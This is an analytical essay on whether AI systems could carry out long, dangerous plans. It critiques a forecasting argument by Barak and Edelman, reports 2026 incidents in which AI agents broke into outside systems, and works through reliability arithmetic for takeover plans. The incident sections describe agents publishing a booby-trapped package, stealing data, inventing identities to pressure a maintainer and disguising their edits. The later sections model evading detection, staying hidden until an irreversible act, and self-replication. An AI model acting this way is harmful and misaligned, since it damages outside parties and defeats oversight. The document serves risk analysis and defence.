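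They call a goal short-term if it leads to something people can judge on its own merits, such as a bridge design, a computer program or a won game of chess. A long-term goal needs a strategy that nobody can judge with confidence until someone has tried it. Their examples include founding many companies to raise money, winning political campaigns in several countries and building laboratories in secret. The argument then runs as follows:

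1. Large social systems are roughly chaotic, which means that small unknowns grow until they ruin a forecast.
2. Beyond some point in the future, a brilliant forecaster therefore does no better than a simple rule of thumb, so extra skill at long-range strategy brings diminishing returns.
3. AI will have its greatest advantages in short-term work.
4. People can use AI systems with short-term goals for that work and make the long-term decisions themselves.
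5. An AI with long-term goals would have to compete with people who have these tools, and would probably have no great advantage over them.

Barak and Edelman illustrate this by comparing two roles for AI in a company. An AI adviser might suggest selling a product at a loss to gain market share, which managers can understand and check. An AI chief executive might instead follow a strategy justified only by an enormous tree of moves and countermoves, as when a chess program gives up its queen. They think the real world is too unpredictable for such strategies to work well, and that sensible boards would not trust them.

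This argument is weaker evidence that long plans are fragile than it may seem. It concerns who has the advantage, and if nobody can see far ahead, defenders can't either. It also concerns strategies that take years. Barak and Edelman expect AI to be most useful over a "not-too-long horizon", which might well include a six-week plan.

### Why weather forecasts fail after about two weeks

Weather is the essay's main example of a limit on prediction. Forecasters start from an imperfect description of the atmosphere, and the errors in it grow. If the errors double every two days, halving the initial error gains only two more days of useful forecast, and making it 1,000 times smaller gains about 20. At that rate, there is no final limit on how far ahead forecasts can reach, but extending them takes large improvements in accuracy.

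The traditional limit of about two weeks depends on a stronger claim, that errors in small features of the weather grow faster than errors in large ones and then spread to the large ones. Suppose, for illustration, that observing the atmosphere at a certain level of detail allows a forecast of 7 days, doubling the detail adds 3.5 days, doubling it again adds 1.75, and so on. The total would approach 14 days but never pass it, however detailed the observations or skilled the forecaster.

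*Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (2025) tests this limit in a new way, using GraphCast, an AI weather model. The researchers repeatedly adjusted the starting conditions to bring the forecast closer to the weather that actually followed. With the best starting conditions they found, forecasts were useful for up to 27.5 days and still statistically better than chance at 33 days.

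Nobody could have made these forecasts at the time, because the method uses the later weather to find the starting conditions. The adjustments may also have compensated for flaws in GraphCast instead of correcting errors in the observations. *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models* (Vonich and Hakim, 2026) reports that such adjustments reduced GraphCast's error over ten days by an average of 86%. When another AI model, Pangu-Weather, was given the same starting conditions, its average improvement never exceeded 21%. If the adjustments had only made the description of the atmosphere more accurate, the two models should have improved by more similar amounts.

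In newer experiments, Vonich and Hakim adjusted GraphCast instead of the starting conditions, and its forecasts improved about as much. We therefore cannot tell from a better forecast whether the observations or the model had been wrong. Vonich and Hakim then accepted changes to the starting conditions only if both models' forecasts improved, which narrowed the gap between the models' average improvements from 64% to 10%. This may be a way to separate errors in the observations from errors in the model.

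The two-week limit now looks less certain than it did in 2022, but these experiments don't give forecasters a way to beat it. Even a reliable 30-day forecast would cover only part of a six-week plan. But the limit applies only to the weather on a particular day. Anyone in Europe can predict in January that July will be warmer, and a critic in the essay's online discussion pointed out that astronomers can estimate how many billions of years the Sun has left. How far ahead a planner can predict depends on what the planner needs to know. An attacker might only need to know that a company will still be using the same software next month.

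Another critic objected that chaos theory applies best to systems that stay within a fixed range, as the weather does. Wealth and technology can keep growing for a very long time, so long-range planning could still help. Barak answered that a simple rule is enough to predict a steady trend, and that the rest is mostly noise in the long run. This is a good answer for someone who only observes the world, but an agent that earns money or buys computers changes its own prospects, and can do so without predicting the details of events around it.

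### Does intelligence help much with long-range decisions?

Barak and Edelman cite advice from Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies forecasting, to show that extra skill stops helping. Tetlock tells forecasters to skip questions that a rule of thumb can answer and questions that nobody can answer, and to concentrate on those in between, where effort helps. This supports the argument in outline but doesn't show where the unanswerable questions begin. That boundary can also move. The essay's chart of weather forecasts shows that better technology has greatly improved accuracy, though accuracy still falls quickly as forecasts look further ahead.

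They also use the scores of Swedish men on tests taken when they entered the army. The table compares some of the occupations, with scores in standard deviations above the average and earnings in thousands of Swedish kronor a year.

| Occupation | Test score | Earnings |
|---|---|---|
| CEOs of firms with 10–24 employees | +0.4 | 675 |
| Mayors | +0.6 | 679 |
| Members of parliament | +0.7 | 802 |
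| CEOs of firms with 250 or more employees | +0.85 | 1,926 |
| Lawyers and judges | +0.9 | 568 |
| Economists | +1.0 | 530 |
| Doctors | +1.2 | 640 |

Barak and Edelman reason that if leadership depended mainly on processing information quickly, leaders would come from the top 0.1% of the population, about three standard deviations above average. But leaders scored lower than doctors, although the heads of large firms earned three times as much.

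This evidence is weak, because people chosen for many qualities will average only moderately high on each. Suppose that success as a chief executive depends equally on 16 unrelated qualities, including intelligence, and that companies hire the best person in 1,000. The people hired would average only 0.84 standard deviations above the mean in intelligence, almost exactly the figure for large Swedish firms, even though more intelligence always helps in this example. Several critics made the same general point without the calculation, and Edelman agreed that the comparison might be the weakest part of the essay. The table also shows that the heads of large firms scored higher than the heads of small ones.

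The AI agents in CEO-Bench are better evidence for the essay's view. A simple program with fixed prices made more money than any of the language models, although its designers had been able to rehearse. METR's finding that models do worse when success is hard to check also fits the essay's view. But these models are still improving, and the results cannot show that a much better model would gain nothing from long-range planning.

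A reader of Barak's blog objected that an AI would need to find only one long-range strategy that worked, so the essay would have to rule out all of them. Barak and Edelman do not need to do this, because they claim only that such strategies are unlikely to give AI a large advantage. The AI would also have to recognise the strategy among many that looked equally promising. If its long-range forecasts were poor, it would tend to choose a plan it had overrated.

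### People with AI tools against an AI with its own goals

Even if a complex world limits all planners, people would need to keep up with AI in the decisions they kept for themselves, and one critic doubted that they could. The head of Amazon might read 1,000 pages of reports in a day, while an AI could take in the company's records directly, perhaps tens of millions of times as much information. An AI that had read everything should have an advantage over a human who decides from short summaries. If AI tools instead do nearly all the analysis and the human just approves the result, the tools together have become a long-range planner.

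Barak replied to similar objections that the argument only requires an AI chief executive to lack the crushing superiority that AI has in chess, not to be worse than a human one. He added that people choose leaders largely because they trust them, so an AI would have to be far better than a human to get the job. Barak and Edelman also argue that checking an answer is easier than finding it. Undergraduates can learn quantum mechanics, for example, though physicists needed decades to discover it. This helps when an AI can explain its advice, but less so when only the passage of time can show whether the advice was good, which is how the essay defines long-term decisions.

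The essay also gives reasons to expect most powerful AI systems to have short-term goals. An AI rewarded only at the end of a long task will seldom earn the reward if any step can lead to a dead end, just as a long plan seldom succeeds when every step must work. Developers therefore have good reason to train AI on short tasks. Barak and Edelman see no reason for an AI rewarded separately for each program it writes to accept a low score on one program for a higher score on a later one.

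In 2022, the essay could reasonably say that reinforcement learning had achieved very little outside games and other simple settings. That claim is now out of date, because reinforcement learning has since helped to produce agents that can finish a work week's worth of programming. But developers still find it easiest to use on work that a computer can check quickly, as one would expect from the essay's argument.

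In the discussion, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI described two ways in which short-term training could produce long-term goals:

- **Learning to avoid discovery.** A company rewards an AI for code that performs well in its first hour of use, and the AI learns to falsify the performance records. The company finds some of these cases weeks later and trains the AI to stop. The AI may become honest, or it may learn to cheat only in ways that nobody will discover later. To do that, it has to care about what happens in the coming weeks.
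- **Protecting an existing goal.** An AI that has somehow acquired a long-term goal has a reason to do well in training, because poor scores would lead its developers to change it. Its good behaviour would look the same as that of an AI that only wanted good scores.

The researcher guessed that there was a 40% chance that tampering would become a significant problem, and a 25% chance that AIs protecting their goals would become a serious problem that simple remedies could not fix. Edelman thought companies would act against tampering because it would hurt their profits, much as they act against dishonest employees. He found it plausible but speculative that AIs would protect their goals. He said they would have to do so extremely consistently to defeat the essay's argument, because otherwise people could still use AI systems without goals they would protect. The researcher replied that people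 might not be able to tell which systems those were. That seems a serious difficulty, since step 4 of the argument assumes that people have tools they can trust.

Many AIs could also weaken human control without sharing a distant plan. Each might deceive the people checking its work just to get its own task marked as a success. People could then no longer rely on some AIs to check the others. Barak's answer was to give each AI a narrow job with its own measure of success, such as writing code or finding faults in another AI's code. The researcher was fairly optimistic about this but unsure how far it would work once people could no longer follow the AIs' disputes.

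By the end, the researcher and Edelman disagreed mostly about probabilities. The researcher put the overall risk at 10–20% and agreed that a takeover was unlikely. Edelman accepted that the essay's argument should lower some people's estimates of the probability of a catastrophe but could not rule one out.

### Why control needs less foresight than prediction

Suppose a spacecraft is 1 metre off its planned path and the error doubles every day. Each time its controllers correct its course, they bring it back to within 1 metre. The table shows how far off it gets.

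| Time between corrections | Largest error |
|---|---|
| 1 day | 2 metres |
| 3 days | 8 metres |
| 7 days | 128 metres |
| 14 days | 16 km |
| No corrections for 30 days | Over 1 million km |

With daily corrections, the spacecraft never strays more than 2 metres off course, whether the journey lasts 30 days or 30 years. Its controllers could not predict where it would drift in a month if they left it alone, but a closed-loop plan only has to forecast as far as its next correction.

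The controllers still need some foresight and some power to act. If the engine can correct errors of up to 100 metres, they can wait at most about six and a half days. If they can also measure and correct the position to within a centimetre, they can wait about 13 days. Better information, a stronger engine and more frequent corrections can therefore partly replace one another. An intelligent opponent makes the task harder because it can deliberately push the spacecraft off course and interfere with its instruments.

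Barak himself describes long tasks this way. He expects a self-driving car to get from New York to Los Angeles by making many short trips from one point to the next. So the essay's doubts about elaborate strategies are compatible with AI carrying out very long tasks.

One participant in the discussion imagined an AI that writes a long-term plan, carries out the first step, then writes a new plan. Each piece of work is short, but the AI behaves as if it had a long-term goal. One of the essay's authors replied that this seemed closer to what they meant by a long-term AI. Such an AI could still work with poor forecasts, because it would discard most of each plan unused.

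The same participant suggested that an AI unable to foresee the best route to power might simply collect money, computers and influence, which are useful on almost any route. It could wait until it was strong enough for a decisive move, and it might not even need to be as good as a human at long-range planning. The authors asked why such an AI would do better than ambitious people using AI tools, and suggested that the same defences, such as cooperation and deterrence, might stop both. This is a good reason to doubt that the AI would win, provided it is not much more capable than everyone else, but not a reason to think its plan would fail because the future is hard to predict.

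### Where long plans are still fragile

Feedback can keep a plan from failing only if the agent can see an error and correct it in time. The claim that long plans are fragile for any agent is therefore strongest for steps where the agent can't do this.

Some steps are slow to show results. If an AI recruits a helper and will not learn for three months whether that person is loyal, it cannot correct a bad choice within a six-week plan. That part of the plan is open-loop, however often the AI revises the rest. More intelligence might help it choose a better helper, but it would still have to predict how someone will behave under pressures that have not yet arisen.

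An agent taking an irreversible step needs to forecast all its important consequences, because it can't undo them. The agent can still prepare carefully, compare several opinions and wait for a good moment, as coup plotters do. By waiting, it can observe the conditions it will act in instead of predicting them a month ahead. But waiting doesn't help if the result depends on how other people respond afterwards.

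Secrecy limits feedback in a different way, because an agent can reveal itself by looking for information, as happened on the road to Kyiv. Its opponents may also let it believe everything is going well while they prepare a response, and frequent checks could then make the plan worse.

The number of uncorrectable steps matters more than the length of the plan. Suppose an agent has a 90% chance of getting each of these steps right and can correct all its other errors. A year-long plan with one uncorrectable step succeeds 90% of the time, while a five-day plan with ten of them succeeds 35% of the time. Length can still matter if a longer wait for results makes each step harder to judge. If that lowers the chance of getting each step right from 90% to 60%, a plan with three such steps succeeds 22% of the time instead of 73%.

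An agent that understood this would look for plans with few steps where a mistake can't be corrected. Defenders can try to make such plans harder to find, for example by hiding which alarms an intruder has set off or by investigating quietly before they respond.

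## The AI security incidents of 2026: harm from short actions

In 2026, AI agents broke into several computer systems belonging to outsiders in attempts to finish research tasks or security exercises. None of the break-ins required a plan lasting weeks. The companies and governments involved have published enough detail to show roughly how long most of the agents acted, how many steps they took and how long before anyone noticed.

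### A research task and two sets of hacking exercises

In June, OpenAI had an internal agent research medical spending. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened from documents tabled in the Australian parliament. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. At around 4–5am on 19 June, Australian time, it turned to a government website that publishes Medicare statistics and found a way to make the server carry out instructions without a password.

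The agent read some of the site's program files and settings and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records, deleted data or set up continuing access. According to the Associated Press story in Fortune's *'Expressed my disappointment'* (2026), Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, called the information "not particularly sensitive" and said that nobody had asked the agent to break in. The agent reached four government systems in all, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026).

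Anthropic's Claude models entered outside systems in four incidents, all during cybersecurity tests. In each test, Claude's task was to break into a fictional organisation's computer and find a hidden piece of information. The instructions said that Claude had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described the first three incidents in July, and its *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* added the fourth in September.

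- **Claude Mythos 5** decided to publish a booby-trapped package on PyPI, the public library that supplies most Python software, because it expected its fictional target to install it. Fifteen real systems installed the package. One of them leaked a security company's credentials, which the model used to enter the company's live database.
- **Claude Opus 4.7** failed to find the information on its intended target, then came across a real company with almost the same name. It attacked that company in four separate runs. In the most aggressive one, it downloaded users' data and deleted an account.
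- **An internal research model** lost its target when the test machine shut down after 24 hours. It searched for the target elsewhere, scanned about 9,000 possible targets, and broke into systems that had nothing to do with the test.
- **An early version of Claude Opus 4.6** accidentally made its own target unreachable. It tried eight times to give up, but the command for ending the task did not work. It then took control of an outsider's machine and read one person's personal information.

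The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran a similar hacking exercise 122 times in July, using seven models. It deliberately gave them internet access and switched off the filters that normally block attacks. In 10 runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. Mythos 5 took 17 of these, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs.

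In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers and invented several identities to press one of them to accept the code. When someone challenged it publicly, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code.

| Agent | Length of action | Documented steps | How people found out | Damage |
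|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agent | About an hour for the Medicare site | No count | OpenAI's review, within 54 days | Read non-public files and data |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 10–34 hours | 1,881 | Anthropic's review in July | Ran code on 15 systems and entered a company's database |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 10–34 hours in each of four runs | 2,074 in one run | Anthropic's review in July | Took users' data and deleted an account |
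| Internal Claude model | 10–34 hours | 1,329 | Anthropic's review in July | Entered outside systems and downloaded files |
| Early Claude Opus 4.6 | 10–34 hours | At least 1,576 | Anthropic's further review, about seven months later | Changed settings and read personal information |
| Agents in the UK test | Up to four days, across 10 runs | 19 unsanctioned actions | Security alert, within four days | None found |

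The step counts are not comparable across the table because Anthropic counts every action a model took, including harmless ones, while the UK institute counts only distinct acts that went beyond the test.

### Few of the steps had to succeed

Mythos 5 reached the real internet by its 30th action and chose its plan by its 69th, but did not publish the package until about its 1,400th. It spent most of the time in between trying to open a PyPI account. The account required an email address, which required a phone number, which cost money, and it could not get the money or the number. Eventually it found a free email service that PyPI had not blocked.

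If all 1,881 actions had needed to succeed, an agent that got each one right 99% of the time would have had about one chance in 160 million of succeeding. But Mythos 5 needed only a handful of successes, such as getting online, opening an account and publishing the package. Most of its failures only delayed it, because nobody was watching and it could try something else. In the terms used earlier, this was a closed-loop plan with very few unrepeatable steps.

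The harmful part of a run could also be much shorter than the whole. In the most aggressive Opus 4.7 run, the attack on the real company took about 150 of the 2,074 actions. If the model worked at a steady pace, the attack lasted between 45 minutes and two and a half hours.

If the agent worked five times as fast as a person, these 34 hours would equal just over four working weeks for a person. That estimate is probably too high, because a competent person would not have needed hundreds of attempts to find an email provider.

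The tests cut some of the runs short. Mythos 5 ran out of time while it was preparing another malicious package, and the early Opus 4.6 used up its computing allowance. Opus 4.7 stopped when it lost access to the company's system. Only the research model stopped on its own, after it recognised the name of a real company. When Anthropic replayed the run from that point, the model backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of the replays. The incidents therefore give only a lower limit on how long these agents can persist.

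### Persistence without a long-range aim

Anthropic found no sign that any of the Claude models had a goal beyond the exercise, coordinated with other agents or tried to hide what it had done. Its experiments suggest that Mythos 5 kept going largely because of momentum. When researchers inserted a reminder of which systems were in scope immediately before a harmful action, the model stopped 90% of the time. When the model took three more turns after the reminder, it stopped only 40% of the time. This fits a suggestion made in the debate over the "hot mess" paper that many errors occur because agents lose track of earlier instructions.

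Anthropic at first blamed the incidents mainly on the faulty test setup, since the models had apparently believed that everything was simulated. It later decided that this belief was too convenient. Separate copies of Mythos 5, shown the evidence one piece at a time, judged that 79% of it came from real systems, but during the run the model had clearly said so for about 1%. Anthropic calls this biased reasoning and says the models also pursued their task recklessly.

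Better information did not reliably stop the attacks. Mythos 5 always abandoned its original route when a message stated outright that the system was on the public internet, but less explicit evidence changed only what it said. In the UK test, an agent reasoned that the website it was using was probably real but still treated the developers there as part of the exercise, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. AISI was not certain in its first report when the agent understood that it was acting in the real world. AISI's October follow-up, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, examined why Mythos 5 attempted the attack.

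### Who noticed, and how late

Most of the organisations the agents broke into seem not to have noticed. OpenAI found the Medicare breach while reviewing records of billions of agent runs, and its security team had documented it by 12 August, 54 days after it happened. The company took another 29 days to tell Australia, which it did by emailing an inbox for tip-offs from the public. Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, read the email a day later and confirmed the weakness on 15 September. According to Information Age, the prime minister's office did not hear of the breach until nine days after the email arrived.

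Bot Mutiny reports that OpenAI has said it wanted to finish its investigation first, but should have shared its early findings sooner. The Australian government is also investigating why its own security agencies missed the breach.

On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had escaped from a test and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Two days later, Anthropic began a search for security incidents that covered about 141,000 runs. It found the first three within a day. The earliest dated from April, and the two affected organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had detected nothing. The search missed the Opus 4.6 incident, which had happened in January. After finding that one in August, Anthropic searched about 481 million records and found no other case as serious.

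Other defences worked much faster. PyPI's security systems removed the malicious package within about an hour. In the UK test, an alert on the morning of 28 July flagged data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff stopped every run within an hour. But the unsanctioned actions had begun on 25 July, and AISI admits it had no monitoring designed to watch the exercise live.

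An agent that started a six-week plan on the day of the Medicare breach could have finished it almost two weeks before 12 August. It might still have been noticed, because six weeks of activity would leave far more traces than one night's. But OpenAI and Anthropic found these incidents by searching their own records of everything their agents had done, and they would have no such records for an agent running on computers that someone else controlled.

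### Two readings of the incidents

One reading of these incidents is that AI agents can do harm even if they can't work reliably for months. The agents broke into real systems within hours or days. They were persistent and mostly used basic techniques, such as guessing weak passwords, and many of their attempts failed. On this view, testing whether an agent can complete a month-long project is a poor way to judge whether it is dangerous.

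In the UK test, one agent left public messages for other agents working on the same exercise, with instructions for reusing accounts it had set up, and later agents found and used them. Short runs could therefore build on one another even if no single agent stayed on course for long.

On the other reading, the incidents were minor and people found out about them. The agents exposed some companies' data and credentials, one person's details and some government files, but there are no reports of anyone being hurt. All the agents ran without some of their usual safeguards, and all except the Medicare agent had instructions to hack something. Anthropic found that the filters on one of its released models would have blocked the three Claude incidents it studied in depth.

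Newer models also behave better. In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. The rates in ordinary use are probably much lower, because the simulation was designed to provoke bad behaviour.

Some facts fit the second reading less well. The Medicare agent was doing an ordinary research task, so this can happen outside hacking exercises. The internal research model installed a remote-control program on one system, and the early Opus 4.6 changed another system's settings to make it easier to enter. Both changes could help an intruder keep access. One of Anthropic's monitoring tools would have flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's written reasoning led the tool to treat the situation as unreal. When researchers hid the reasoning, the tool flagged about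 half.

The first reading is convincing for break-ins and data theft, the only harms these agents achieved. It would extend to a catastrophe only if some short action could do enormous damage, or if many small ones could add up before defenders responded, since discovering one attempt tends to make the next harder. None of the incidents tested either possibility.

These incidents suggest that the damage depends more on the target than on the plan's length. Mythos 5's package reached only 15 systems, probably all belonging to security companies that routinely check new software. The agent in the UK test targeted code that people actually used, and could have reached many more systems with little extra work if the maintainer had accepted its changes. AISI says the margin between failure and success was narrow in several cases and depended on people being vigilant. Software that millions of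 people rely on usually gets closer scrutiny, so an agent would probably need more skill or many more attempts to compromise it.

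## How reliable a dangerous AI plan would have to be

The agents in the 2026 incidents did their damage within hours or days, but many people worry more about an AI that could follow a plan of its own for weeks. In February 2026, a writer on an online forum estimated when that would become likely. The writer started from a 50% time horizon of five hours, assumed that it would double every seven months, and used a Weibull curve with κ fixed at 0.7. On these assumptions, an AI would have a 50% chance of completing a month-long plan in January 2029. A month-long plan is one that would take a skilled person 160 hours, so an agent working five times as fast could finish it in 32 hours. The table shows the estimated chance of completing plans of four lengths.

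| Date | 50% horizon | One week (40 hours) | Two weeks (80 hours) | One month (160 hours) | Three months (480 hours) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | 5 hours | 5% | 0.8% | About 0% | About 0% |
| September 2026 | 10 hours | 16% | 5% | 0.8% | About 0% |
| April 2027 | 20 hours | 32% | 16% | 5% | 0.2% |
| November 2027 | 40 hours | 50% | 32% | 16% | 2% |
| June 2028 | 80 hours | 65% | 50% | 32% | 9% |
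| January 2029 | 160 hours | 77% | 65% | 50% | 22% |

The writer considered κ the most important number to watch, because it strongly affects plans much longer than the horizon. With a 40-hour horizon, a month-long plan succeeds 9% of the time if κ is 0.9, and 31% if κ is 0.37, the value for people. But κ does not affect the January 2029 date. An agent has even odds of completing a plan as long as its 50% horizon, whatever κ is, so the date depends only on how fast the horizon grows.

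### The 40-hour horizon came a year early

The horizon has grown much faster than the writer assumed. Faisal reports that it was about a work week in METR's November 2026 results. The estimate was that it would reach 40 hours a year later. METR's staff did not expect such fast growth either. When one of them informally asked colleagues how likely the horizon was to pass 32 hours by the end of 2026, ten people gave an average probability of 29%.

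Signs of faster growth were already visible when the writer made the estimate. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a post about METR's early 2026 figures, calculated that horizons were growing about tenfold a year, or doubling every 3.6 months. The post predicted a return to slower growth in 2026 or 2027, but the latest doubling time is still 3.6 months. At that rate, the horizon will reach 160 hours in about June 2027, a year and a half earlier than the writer estimated. If growth slows to a doubling every seven months, it will get there in January 2028.

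The 40-hour figure could be wrong by a lot. If it is off by up to the factor of 2.3 that ErnestScribbler considered, the true horizon is between 17 and 92 hours, and the chance of completing a month-long plan is between 4% and 36%.

The estimated date is later for ordinary work. The research tasks that OpenAI's staff delegated in October 2026 implied a horizon of only about two hours and 20 minutes. An agent with that horizon would complete a 160-hour plan about 1% of the time if κ is 0.44, the value those figures suggest, and practically never if κ is 0.7. Its horizon would need to double about six times to reach 160 hours, which would happen in September 2028 or spring 2029 at the two growth rates that fit OpenAI's data. The original date could therefore be about right for messy work, though it is probably much too late for work that a computer can check.

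A 50% chance of success is an arbitrary standard, and a planner with only one chance might want much better odds. To have a 90% chance of completing a 160-hour plan in one unbroken attempt, an AI would need a 50% horizon of about 2,400 hours (more than a year of human work) if κ is 0.7, or about 26,000 hours if κ is 0.37. The second figure is higher because a lower κ makes an agent less reliable on tasks shorter than its horizon. Both figures assume that nobody checks or repeats any of the work.

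### Splitting the plan into parts

The forum writer argued that splitting a plan among several agents would not overcome these limits and was strictly worse than letting one agent attempt all of it. With a 40-hour horizon and κ at 0.7, a single agent completes the 160-hour plan 16% of the time. If ten agents do 16 hours each, all ten succeed only 2.6% of the time, and if sixteen agents do ten hours each, all sixteen succeed 1.5% of the time. This happens because, on a Weibull curve with κ below 1, an agent is most likely to fail early in a task, and every new agent has to go through that early stretch again.

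This comparison leaves out the main reason for splitting work, which is that it can be checked between parts. A 10-hour part succeeds 77% of the time on the first try. If a checker catches every fault, one retry raises that to 95% and two raise it to 99%. The table shows the effect on the whole sixteen-part plan.

| Share of faults caught | No retries | One retry per part | Two retries per part |
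|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1.5% | 42% | 82% |
| Nine in ten | 1.5% | 31% | 54% |
| Half | 1.5% | 9% | 10% |

With two retries and perfect checking, splitting the plan into sixteen parts raises the chance of success from 16% to 82%. This takes about 205 hours of work on average, plus the time spent checking. An agent that instead restarted the whole plan after each failure would need up to ten attempts to reach 82%, and would work about 800 hours on average if it discovered each failure only at the end.

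The writer's other calculations support splitting the work. A company that breaks an 80-hour job into eight parts and has people check each one pays about $5,100, plus some coordination, compared with $11,700 for the undivided job. The writer found that a chain of ten trades between agents would almost certainly finish, after about 230 hours, if the agents repeated each trade until it worked. The writer treats this as a different case because no agent would hold the whole plan. But one agent could keep the plan in a file, hand out the parts and check what came back. The writer assumes that coordination would take 140 hours, almost as much work as the plan itself, and that nobody could retry any of that either.

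Even the 1.5% figure may be too low. It is based on the assumption that κ is below 1 because agents become less likely to fail as they get further into a task. If the cause is instead that METR's tasks are a mixture of easy and hard ones, a fresh agent is not especially likely to fail at the start, and handing over the work adds much less risk of failure than the formula implies.

The benefit of splitting a plan into parts depends on how many faults the checker catches. With two retries per part, the checker has to catch about 60% of faults for splitting to beat attempting the plan whole. Good automated tests can easily do that for a program, but it is harder for another copy of the same model. The forum writer assumed that an AI checking similar work could spot 90% of faults but would miss half of those because it shared the first agent's blind spots. It would then catch only 45%, and the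 plan would succeed about 9% of the time.

Faults that recur are as damaging as undetected ones. Suppose half of the failures have a cause that would defeat every retry, such as a false belief about how a bank checks its customers. Then the sixteen-part plan could succeed at most 14% of the time, even if the agent detected every failure and could retry without limit. To do better, the agent would have to change its method or find a route that avoids the difficult part.

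### Trying again after a failure

An AI may also be able to start again after the whole plan fails. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p. After a failure, the effort ends for good with probability d, perhaps because someone shuts the AI down or it runs out of money. Otherwise, the AI can try again with the same p and d.

Let E be the chance that it eventually succeeds. It can succeed on the first attempt, with probability p. Or it can fail but stay free to continue, with probability (1 − p)(1 − d), in which case its chance of eventual success is E again. So

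E = p + (1 − p)(1 − d)E

Moving the E terms to one side gives E × [1 − (1 − p)(1 − d)] = p. The part in square brackets equals p + (1 − p)d, so

E = p / (p + (1 − p)d)

The table gives E for three kinds of attempt. The middle row is the month-long plan with a 40-hour horizon.

| Chance that one attempt succeeds | d = 0.01 | d = 0.1 | d = 0.5 | d = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50% | 9% | 2% | 1% |
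| 16% | 95% | 66% | 28% | 18% |
| 50% | 99% | 91% | 67% | 53% |

The formula is simpler in terms of odds, because the odds of eventual success are the odds of success on one attempt divided by d. An AI that loses everything in one failure out of ten therefore has ten times the odds of an AI that gets a single attempt. Defenders who raise d from 0.1 to 0.5 cut the AI's odds of eventual success to a fifth, the same effect as cutting its odds on each attempt to a fifth.

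A plan's success rate is therefore a poor measure of danger unless we also know what happens after a failure. To have an even chance of eventually succeeding, an AI needs to succeed on 47% of attempts if d is 0.9, but only 9% if d is 0.1 and 1% if d is 0.01. Among the incidents of 2026, one Claude model's break-in went undiscovered for about seven months, while an alert in the UK test led staff to stop every run within an hour.

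The formula assumes that attempts are independent, but often they are not. Suppose half of all plans can never work and the other half work on 32% of attempts. The average success rate per attempt is still 16%, but when d is 0.1, the chance of eventual success drops from 66% to 41%, because retrying a plan that can never work does not help. When d is 0.9, the chance hardly changes, since few AIs get a second attempt. Correlation between attempts therefore reduces the risk most when the AI is hard to stop.

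The formula also assumes that neither side learns from failed attempts. If each failure alerts defenders and halves the AI's chance on the next attempt, an AI that starts at 16% eventually succeeds 26% of the time instead of 66%, with d at 0.1. If the AI learns more than the defenders, and its chance doubles to 32% after the first failure and stays there, it eventually succeeds 78% of the time. Both sides can also learn at once, as Russia and Ukraine did after the advance on Kyiv.

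Defenders can learn only from failures they notice and understand. A rejected password may leave one line in a log that nobody reads, but someone who refuses to be recruited has a reason to warn others. The value of d could therefore differ greatly between two AIs with the same success rate.

### One irreversible act

An AI might try to do all its damage at once, for example by releasing a dangerous organism or getting malicious code into software that millions of machines install automatically. Preparing might take from hours to weeks, but the act itself could be over in minutes. The AI would have to stay hidden only until then, and would not need to survive afterwards.

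The AI can fail many times while preparing, as long as no failure gives it away. If preparation is as hard as the month-long plan above, so that each attempt succeeds 16% of the time, and d is 0.1, the AI would eventually be ready 66% of the time. If the act then worked one time in four, the whole plan would succeed about 16% of the time. More retries could raise the chance that the AI gets ready, but not the chance that the act then works, so the AI would need to be most reliable at the act itself, the step it could least easily practise.

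A person could supply much of the persistence that agents lack. Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, argues that the basic danger of a superhuman AI is that it confers power and lowers the barriers to dangerous technologies, whether or not it escapes control. Nielsen thinks that many people wrongly dismiss the whole risk because they find a rogue AI implausible. The forum estimate excluded misuse, but it did consider a state that runs 50 agents at once on week-long tasks. With a 40-hour horizon, about 25 of them would succeed, and human planners could combine the results, so no agent would need to stay on course for a month.

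The number of attackers matters too. If 100 separate groups each had a 1% chance of success, there would be a 63% chance that at least one succeeded. Catching one group would not stop the others, unless it showed defenders how to fix a weakness that all of them relied on.

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor recommend putting the main defences at such openings instead of inside AI models. In their example, an attacker asks a model to write a persuasive email. The model cannot tell whether the email is for marketing or fraud, because only the attacker knows how it fits with the other steps. Email filters and secure browsers can still stop the fraud. For biological weapons, they suggest screening people's orders for the materials. Each such defence adds a step at which an attacker may get only one try.

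They also point out that defenders can use AI to find flaws in their own systems before attackers do. This has become more important as models have improved, but systems stay vulnerable until people install the repair, and an attacker with a short plan can exploit that delay.

### An AI that keeps itself running

A different kind of AI might copy itself to computers that its developers did not control, then pay for them by working or stealing. Its plan would have no end date, so it would have to keep deceiving customers, banks and hosting companies. But it could lose some of its accounts, customers and copies without the plan failing.

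The forum writer worked out the finances of an agent that sells 40-hour jobs for $6,000 each, with a second AI checking its work. The agent has a 40-hour horizon, so half of its finished jobs are good. The checker rejects 45% of the bad ones, so 64% of the jobs customers receive are good. Computing costs about $1,000 per delivered job, and the business makes $2–3 million a year.

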